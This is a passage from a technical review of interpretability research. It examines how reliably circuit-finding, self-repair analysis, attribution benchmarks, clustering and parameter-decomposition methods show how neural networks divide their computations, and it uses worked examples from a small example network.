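| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal, a result that is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

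### Specificity and consistency

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. For circuits of heads and blocks, removing the task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage when units were scored with integrated gradients, and 5.4 points more with RelP. For circuits of neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. In one Llama model, 17 components, 14 of them feedforward blocks, belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Such components may be necessary for a task because almost everything the model does depends on them.

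Neuron circuits were more specific but much less consistent from prompt to prompt. A task's circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts. With integrated gradients, this circuit typically included 89% of the heads and blocks in a single prompt's top 10%, but only 4% of the neurons.

The low figure for neurons may partly reflect the size of the circuits. Even the smallest circuits tested contained 1% of the neurons, or more than 2,000. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for verb agreement, so many of the neurons in these larger circuits may have had low scores that varied by chance.

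Held-out prompts can also be too similar to the original ones. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues addresses this for the two-names task with a private test set of new names and objects. New sentence structures would be an even harder test, as they were for the verb-agreement circuit in Pythia-1b.

### When later layers make up for the loss

If later layers compensate for a removed component, its removal has little effect even though it normally contributes a lot. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing two changes in the logit of the correct next word:

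self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

The direct effect is what a component adds to the logit without going through later components. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the attention heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens from its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, an effect called self-repair, but the amount varied greatly. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

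One cause is that some later neurons partly cancel what an earlier component writes, so removing that component also removes the cancellation. Neuron t does this in the example network, which is why removing a alone leaves y unchanged. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda studied one head at the points in the text where it had the largest direct effect. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of that effect. In Pythia-160M, the neurons that compensated most for one head changed from prompt to prompt.

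Attention heads can compensate in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed three GPT-2 heads that copy the correct name in the two-names task. Two later heads that normally suppress copied names accounted for 39% of the resulting self-repair.

Removal tests are still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so these few still stand out after partial repair. Components of borderline importance are more likely to fall on the wrong side of a cut-off.

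### When removal creates unnatural states

Some self-repair comes from the model's final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, which lowers the divisor to S′ and amplifies everything that remains. If no other component comes after the head, the change in the correct logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

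Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head gives a logit of (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, even though the head's contribution was positive. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they set a head in Pythia-160M to zero. They estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a typical head's direct effect in many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

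This kind of repair is a side effect of the experiment, not a backup system in the network. Rushing and Nanda recommend not setting activations to zero, holding the normalisation at its original value, or changing individual paths instead of whole components.

Removing a circuit can also leave the model with a mixture of signals that no input would produce. When Shi and colleagues used replacement values from an altered prompt, removing the two-names or greater-than circuit changed the output more than replacing all of the model's activations did. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros, probably because activations taken entirely from one altered prompt are consistent with each other, while a partial replacement mixes signals from two prompts. A large change in output after removing a circuit may therefore be partly due to this conflict. Sufficiency tests face a related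 problem if a circuit works only because neurons that were originally silent become active.

### When many circuits pass

Several circuits can pass the same sufficiency test, as with the interchangeable neurons a and b in the example network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

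Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

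Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation of this kind. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

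These counts include circuits that differ only by a connection with no effect, so they overstate the number of different mechanisms. Requiring circuits to be minimal would remove many of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit still didn't single out one explanation. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control the network, but that a claim to have found the mechanism needs stricter criteria.

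*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar ambiguity in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers ran the search three times, each time with different words of similar frequency. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on words from another search was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on the words used to find it.

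The circuits for rare and common words also differed, but connections found for only one frequency range kept 81% to 97% of their accuracy benefit on the other ranges. In a check on small transformers trained to follow two rules that used different components, the same procedure correctly detected the difference. Different circuits are therefore not enough to show different mechanisms, and researchers should test each circuit on the other's inputs.

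Changing the scoring method can alter a circuit more than changing the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the circuits of heads and blocks that integrated gradients found had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23 with those that RelP found for the same task. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

### Which methods find circuits best?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods on the two-names task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and adds up how far each result is from 1, so a perfect method would score 0. The table shows three of the comparisons.

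| Method | Two names, GPT-2 | Two names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients along inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

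Integrated gradients along a path between the altered and original inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Patching each connection measures that connection's exact effect, so the method's poor results on Qwen-2.5 are surprising. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is slow. Patching also measures connections one at a time, so it can miss interactions between them.

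Methods that select whole components did poorly partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes small circuits impossible. The benchmark also favours methods that take replacement values from altered prompts, because its evaluation uses the same kind of replacement.

High faithfulness does not prove that a method found the right connections, so Mueller and colleagues also tested methods on a model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method, a version of integrated gradients that varies the activations instead of the input, separated the circuit's connections from the others with an AUC of 0.81. Patching each connection scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 from scoring connections at random.

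A later competition used the same benchmark, and Arad and colleagues report that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked especially well. This fits a result from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where keeping only the connections found in most repeated searches raised accuracy by about 5 points.

### Testing a score with random weights

A neuron score should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this for maps of important pixels by replacing the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer until the whole network is random, or in one layer while the others keep their trained weights. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned.

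According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail this check. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient as it passes back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that DeepLIFT and the methods that leave gradients unmodified do produce different attributions when the weights are randomized.

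The outcome can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check, so a failure on one dataset may be due more to the dataset than to the method.

For neurons, a useful variant changes only the weights after the layer in question. If we reverse the sign of s in the example network's output, the activations of a, b and c stay at 2, 2 and 1, but the conductances of a and b change from 1 to −3. Ranking neurons by activation always fails this variant. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a score can respond to the weights and still miss redundant neurons.

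### A checklist for published claims

1. Did the researchers both remove the set and test it alone?
2. Which replacement values did they use, and does the result hold with others?
3. Did they compare it with random sets of the same size, type and layers?
4. Did they test it on new inputs, including differently structured ones?
5. Does removing the set harm other classes or tasks just as much?
6. Does the result hold for individual inputs as well as on average?
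7. Did they check for compensation by later layers and for silent neurons becoming active?
8. Does a repeated search, or another scoring method, find the same set? If not, do the different sets work equally well on each other's inputs?
9. Do the neuron scores change when the weights are random?

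## Whether a trained network divides into functional parts

Tests of a circuit check whether a set of neurons produces one chosen behaviour. A broader question is whether the whole network divides into parts that each perform their own task. If so, we could study one part at a time, as programmers do with the functions of a program.

Researchers use the word "modular" for three different properties:

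- **Structural modules:** groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups
- **Functional specialisation:** parts that the network needs for some tasks but not for others
- **Reuse:** a single part that does the same job wherever the network needs it

Structural modularity, specialisation and reuse do not guarantee one another. In the example network, no connection joins neurons a, b, s and t to neurons c and u, so the hidden layers form two structural modules. The first computes min(4x, 2) and the second computes x. But the output depends on both modules for every positive input, so neither specialises in particular inputs. Neurons a and b both compute 2x with separate weights, so there is no reuse between them either.

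### Clusters in the wiring

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) looks for structural modules by treating a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the absolute value of each weight gives the strength of a connection. A good division into groups has a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is each neuron's total connection strength, summed over the group. In the example with six hidden neurons, separating {a, b, s, t} from {c, u} cuts no connections, so the n-cut is 0. Separating {a, s} from the rest gives 2/4 + 2/6 ≈ 0.83. Separating the first layer from the second cuts every connection and gives 2, the maximum for two groups.

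Checking every possible division would take too long, so an algorithm called spectral clustering finds an approximate solution. A network can also have a low n-cut because it has a few large weights and many small ones. The study therefore compared each network with 320 copies whose weights it had shuffled within each layer.

The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and pruning had removed 90% of their weights. The table shows how many of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies. Dropout sets random activations to 0 during training.

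| Training data | Without dropout | With dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 7 | 10 |
| Pictures of clothing | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 9 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. Low accuracy doesn't explain this, because the networks with and without dropout both classified about 42% of test images correctly. Overfitting is not an obvious explanation either, since in another experiment all ten networks that memorised random labels were more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

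No network trained on random images that it could not learn was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. This suggests that clusters form because the network learns something, rather than as a side effect of the training algorithm. But the clusters are far from isolated. With four groups, the average n-cuts of networks trained on real images were between 1.7 and 2.1, so roughly half of a typical group's connection strength led to other groups.

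*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to larger networks. Six ImageNet classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Versions of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 usually weren't, unless training included both dropout and pruning. The amount of structure therefore depends on a network's training as well as its design.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters form when a task has independent parts. They placed two digits side by side and trained networks to give their sum modulo 10, which requires recognising each digit separately. For comparison, other networks were given two pictures of the same digit and trained to name it. The networks that added digits were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were not lower in absolute terms, so the result only weakly supports the idea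 that independent subtasks produce clusters.

### What the clusters do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters have functions by comparing them with random groups of neurons of the same size in the same layer (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*). They measured a cluster's importance by how much accuracy dropped when they removed it.

Clusters were among the most damaging groups to remove more often than chance predicts, but the average cluster was not always important. When clusters were found from the weights of the whole network, removing one from an ImageNet VGG-16 did on average roughly 1.5 times as much damage as removing a random group. In a VGG trained on CIFAR-10, removing a cluster did only about half as much damage as removing a random group. A low average can therefore include a few very important clusters among many unimportant ones.

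Hod and colleagues also tested whether the neurons in a cluster belong together. They generated an image to activate each cluster as strongly as possible and did the same for random groups of neurons. The clusters usually responded more strongly to their images. But removing a cluster tended to affect the classes more evenly than removing a random group, even in the ImageNet VGG-16, where removing clusters did more damage overall. The clusters seem to correspond to visual features that many classes share, which fits the heavy overlap between class pathways.

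Whether two neurons belong together also depends on how we define similar function. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped neurons by what makes them respond and, separately, by how they affect the output. Different measures of the same property usually produced similar groups, but there was little agreement between the groups based on responses and those based on effects.

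The first layer of the example network shows why. For inputs between 0 and 1, the activations of a, b and c rise together, so every pair has a correlation of 1. We can compare their effects using the cosine similarity of their gradients over the same inputs. This is 1 for a and b but 0.71 for a and c, because a stops affecting the output above x = 0.5 while c does not.

### How much separation does specialisation require?

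A network designed with two modules allows a more direct test of whether structure leads to specialisation. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) gave each module a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only the information about whether that digit was odd or even.

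They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. The structural modularity of this network is

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection is present and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections disappear.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a module's output layer to name each digit, compared the module's activity across inputs that shared a digit, and searched for the weights needed to recognise each digit. The first two measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, meaning fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present. The third rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was above about 0.4.

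The difference may arise because the first two measures detect information about a digit whether or not the network uses it. A module can receive information about the other digit without doing anything important with it. The search for necessary weights is closer to a test of function, and it found specialisation at less extreme levels of separation.

Later experiments with smaller modules confirmed that modular structure alone is not enough to produce specialisation. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4. Strong correlation between the two digits prevented specialisation, since one digit helped to predict the other. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. Large networks with spare capacity may therefore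 specialise little, though these results come from a very simple task.

### Specialisation without reuse

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched for functional parts without first dividing the network into clusters. They looked for sets of weights instead of neurons because a network can pass information for two tasks through the same neuron but use different weights to process it.

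Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the full task and freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a 90% probability of being kept.
3. Train these probabilities on one subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 50%.

Each weight is either kept or removed. Allowing the mask to scale weights, as per-input gates scale channels, could change what the network computes.

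In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers. Applying the mask for one operation to a feedforward network tended to make it perform that operation even when the input specified the other, which is good evidence of specialisation.

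In the test of reuse, networks computed two separate sums, a + b and c + d. A single set of weights could have performed both additions, but the networks mostly learned addition twice. The table gives the accuracy of a feedforward network, which would be correct 1% of the time by guessing.

| Weights kept | a + b correct | c + d correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those selected for a + b | 100% | 1% |
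| All except those selected for a + b | 20% | 94% |

In an LSTM, removing the weights selected for a + b reduced accuracy on a + b to 2% and left accuracy on c + d at 100%. Together, the two experiments suggest that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on whether the operations are the same. Csordás and colleagues think that reuse is difficult because ordinary weights must both bring information from different places to the same part of the network and keep it in a format that this part can process.

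They found a similar lack of reuse when a network learned to recognise digits whose pixels they had rearranged differently for each task. A new first layer could undo each rearrangement, so the later layers could have stayed the same. But the network shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of unused ones. It shared many more in the later layers when the search started with a higher probability of keeping weights from earlier tasks, so the amount of reuse depended on the search's starting point as well as on the tasks.

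Csordás and colleagues also looked for weights that matter to only one class in CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained a mask on all images except those of one class, then tested the masked network on every class. Accuracy fell sharply for the missing class and only slightly for the others. When the missing class was "airplane", the network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Image classifiers can therefore contain weights that mainly serve one class, even though their wiring clusters do not correspond to classes.

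Csordás and colleagues' conclusions about language tasks are less secure. They trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, then fitted a mask to examples in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the "jump" action, and both types of network they tested did much worse on combined commands with the mask applied. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of a general rule. But the mask only had to preserve performance on the limited examples, so it may have kept a shortcut that works on them and removed a general rule that the full network uses.

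Learned masks also need a comparison with untrained networks. Béna and Goodman point out that a mask can select a subnetwork that performs well even when the weights are random. They checked that their masks worked substantially better in trained networks.

### A formal test for classifiers

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a pass-or-fail test of whether a classifier divides into class-specific parts. For each class, they copy the trained network, freeze the copy's weights and learn a mask that removes half of its neurons or channels. Each reduced copy, or component, scores its own class, and the combined prediction is the class with the highest score.

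The components must meet three conditions:

- **Agreement:** near decision boundaries, the combined prediction differs from the original network's for at most 10% of inputs.
- **Separation:** no two components have a Jaccard similarity above 0.5.
- **Reduction:** every component leaves out at least 30% of the original units.

Two networks can have the same overall accuracy but different decision boundaries, so agreement near the boundaries is a stricter test. Measuring the distance to a boundary is difficult, so Lee and colleagues use the gap between the two highest logits. They test the 20% of inputs with the smallest gaps.

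A small version of the language model BERT passed on DBPedia-14, a dataset of texts in 14 categories. The table compares the learned masks with two pruning methods, Wanda and mutual-information pruning. Wanda uses the size of each weight and the activations it multiplies to find and remove weights with little influence. Overlap is the highest Jaccard similarity between any two components.

| Method | Disagreement | Overlap | Result |
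| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned masks, uniform start | 0.052 | 0.363 | Pass |
| Learned masks, start based on weight size | 0.127 | 0.922 | Fail |
| Wanda, individual weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | Fail |
| Wanda, whole neurons | 0.380 | 0.989 | Fail |
| Mutual information, whole neurons | 0.349 | 0.867 | Fail |

Removing individual weights with Wanda produced components that reproduced the original predictions almost perfectly but were nearly identical to each other. Agreement with the original predictions is therefore not enough on its own to show that a network divides into distinct functional parts.

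The same BERT model failed on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories. The overlap was 0.395, well within the limit, but the disagreement was 0.2125. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, also failed on CIFAR-10. With masks on whole channels or neurons, their components were separate but disagreed too much with the original network. Masks on individual weights could improve agreement, but only by making the components overlap heavily.

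Passing doesn't mean that every component works well by itself. On DBPedia-14, the worst component disagreed with the original network on 51% of the inputs near the boundary. The combined prediction was still accurate because the other components' scores could compensate.

### Is the separation found or created?

The separation condition is easier to meet than it appears. Two random selections of half the neurons have an expected Jaccard similarity of 0.5/(2 − 0.5) = 0.33, so an overlap of 0.363 is close to chance. The masks also remove half of the units by design, so they always meet the reduction condition. Random masks would therefore usually pass two of the three conditions, and only the agreement condition tests whether the selected neurons can perform the task.

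Starting the masks from weight size instead of uniform values raised the overlap between classes from 0.363 to 0.922, with the same network, data and amount of pruning. A uniform start gives every neuron the same initial chance of being kept, while a start based on weight size biases every class's mask towards the same neurons with large weights. The overlap therefore depends partly on the search.

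The uniform start also gave lower disagreement, so the search wasn't sacrificing accuracy to create separate parts. BERT can clearly produce its predictions on DBPedia-14 from 14 fairly different sets of neurons, but this doesn't mean that it normally uses a separate set for each class. The Wanda result shows that the classes can also share almost all of their remaining weights, with the pruned networks agreeing even more closely with the original. A network with enough redundancy could allow both solutions.

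Two further experiments would help distinguish between these possibilities. One would repeat the search for the same class with different random seeds. If the resulting masks overlap no more than masks for different classes do, the selected neurons are probably interchangeable. The other would remove from the full network the neurons that only one component uses. If those neurons serve only one class, the network's performance on the other classes should be largely unaffected.

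### Are language models more modular than image models?

Lee and colleagues conclude that decomposition depends on the architecture. They suggest that BERT represents classes in sparse, separate parts, while image models spread this information over shared features, but the evidence is too limited for such a general claim. BERT passed on one dataset and failed on the other, and they tested both image models on the same dataset. They didn't test any architecture on both text and images, so the results can't separate the effects of architecture, data type and task difficulty.

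Lee and colleagues are more cautious about the difference between the two language tasks. They suggest that each component's function may be harder to perform when there are fewer, broader categories, but acknowledge that the datasets differ in many other ways.

The definition of "near the boundary" may also favour easy tasks. The test uses the 20% of inputs with the smallest gaps between logits, however large those gaps are. If a model is confident about nearly every input, many of these inputs may not be close to a boundary. Using the same absolute gap for every model wouldn't fully solve this, because different models can have logits on different scales.

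Csordás and colleagues found class-specific weights in CIFAR-10 image classifiers, which also counts against a simple division between language and vision. Their test removed the weights that only one class needed and kept those that classes share, whereas Lee and colleagues require each class to work with half of the channels and limit how much the classes can share. An image network could therefore pass the first test but fail the second if it had a large shared part and a small part for each class.

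### Dividing the weights instead of the neurons

Dividing a network into groups of neurons cannot separate computations that share a neuron. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the network's weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, represents all the weights together as a sum of components. Each component can contribute small amounts to many weights across several layers, and components can share neurons.

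The example network shows what this changes. These are the weights from the first layer to the second:

| | From a | From b | From c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To t | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To u | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can divide the table into two components, one with the four weights that carry a + b to s and t, and the other with the weight from c to u. We don't need to decide how to divide the credit between a and b, because their sum is a single quantity in the first component.

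Braun and colleagues train the components so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for each input, and each one is simple. A component is simple if its weight matrices have low rank, which means it depends on and changes only a few combinations of activations.

For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output. It adds together the most influential components, runs the network with only those weights, and trains the components to reproduce the original output. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the components to reproduce the original network's hidden activations, because the selected components might otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

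In tests on three small networks whose mechanisms were known, the method recovered all three sets of mechanisms with only small errors. One network represented more features than it had neurons, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its computations over several layers.

These results show that weights can be a better unit than neurons when computations overlap. But the method required too much computation for large networks, since each component has as many parameters as the original network. Braun and colleagues also list two other problems to solve: the method's sensitivity to training settings and the quality of its gradient estimates.

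### Decomposing a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, divides each weight matrix into parts called subcomponents. Each subcomponent has rank one, so it responds to one weighted sum of the layer's inputs and changes the layer's outputs in fixed proportions. Both components in the example above also have rank one.

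A second neural network estimates the importance of each subcomponent at each word position, as a number g between 0 and 1. Multiplying the subcomponent by any number between g and 1 should leave the output the same. This means we should be able to remove a subcomponent completely or partly if its importance is 0, but must keep it fully active if its importance is 1.

In the example, suppose we multiply the component that carries a + b by m. At x = 1, s becomes 4m and t becomes max(0, 4m − 2). Their difference stays at 2 as long as m is at least 0.5, so the component's importance is 0.5. At x = 0.5, any reduction in m lowers the output, so the importance is 1. The component that carries c has an importance of 1 at both inputs.

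The output should stay the same for every allowed combination of multipliers, not only when all unimportant subcomponents are absent. Otherwise, two subcomponents with opposite effects could both appear unimportant because removing them together leaves the output unchanged. Checking every combination would be impossible, so the method tests random combinations and ones chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible. Penalties favour low importance scores and subcomponents that the model rarely needs.

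The final decomposition had 9,972 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 (2.1%) had an importance above 0 at each word position. Many had recognisable roles. Those in the attention layers often spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head is not always the right unit. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the subcomponents to trace circuits and edit part of the model's computation for predicting emotions.

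They measured how well the decomposition preserved the model's abilities by comparing the decomposition's prediction error with the original model's error at earlier points in training. The last column of the table shows how much of the original training would have produced the same error.

| Subcomponents active | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
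| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

By this measure, using only the subcomponents identified as important therefore loses most of the benefit of training. The measure is severe because improvement slows as training continues, so a small increase in error can correspond to a large share of the training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study in which replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder left the equivalent of 10% of training. The models are very different, but Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the weight matrices in every layer rather than a single layer.

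They also compared the method with transcoders on the same model. When each method used its standard training objective, parameter decomposition gave a lower prediction error for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the objectives matched, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

A more serious problem is that the decomposition fails when tested against harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for such combinations and measured how much they changed the model's predictions. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. The subcomponents therefore do not meet the strict requirement that they be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable, but this leaves open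 how much resistance is enough.

The importance scores also come from a trained network that adapts to each input, so choosing which weights to keep could itself help produce the right answer, as it can with per-input gates. Testing random and harmful combinations reduces this risk, because the model must also work when the unimportant subcomponents are partly active.

Finally, the method assumes that the model uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and it trains the subcomponents to fit this assumption. Finding that only 2.1% of subcomponents are active is therefore not independent evidence that the model is modular. For comparison, researchers could apply the same decomposition to an untrained model or to one with shuffled weights, like those in the clustering studies, allow the same number of active subcomponents, and measure how accurately each decomposition reproduces its own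 model's outputs.
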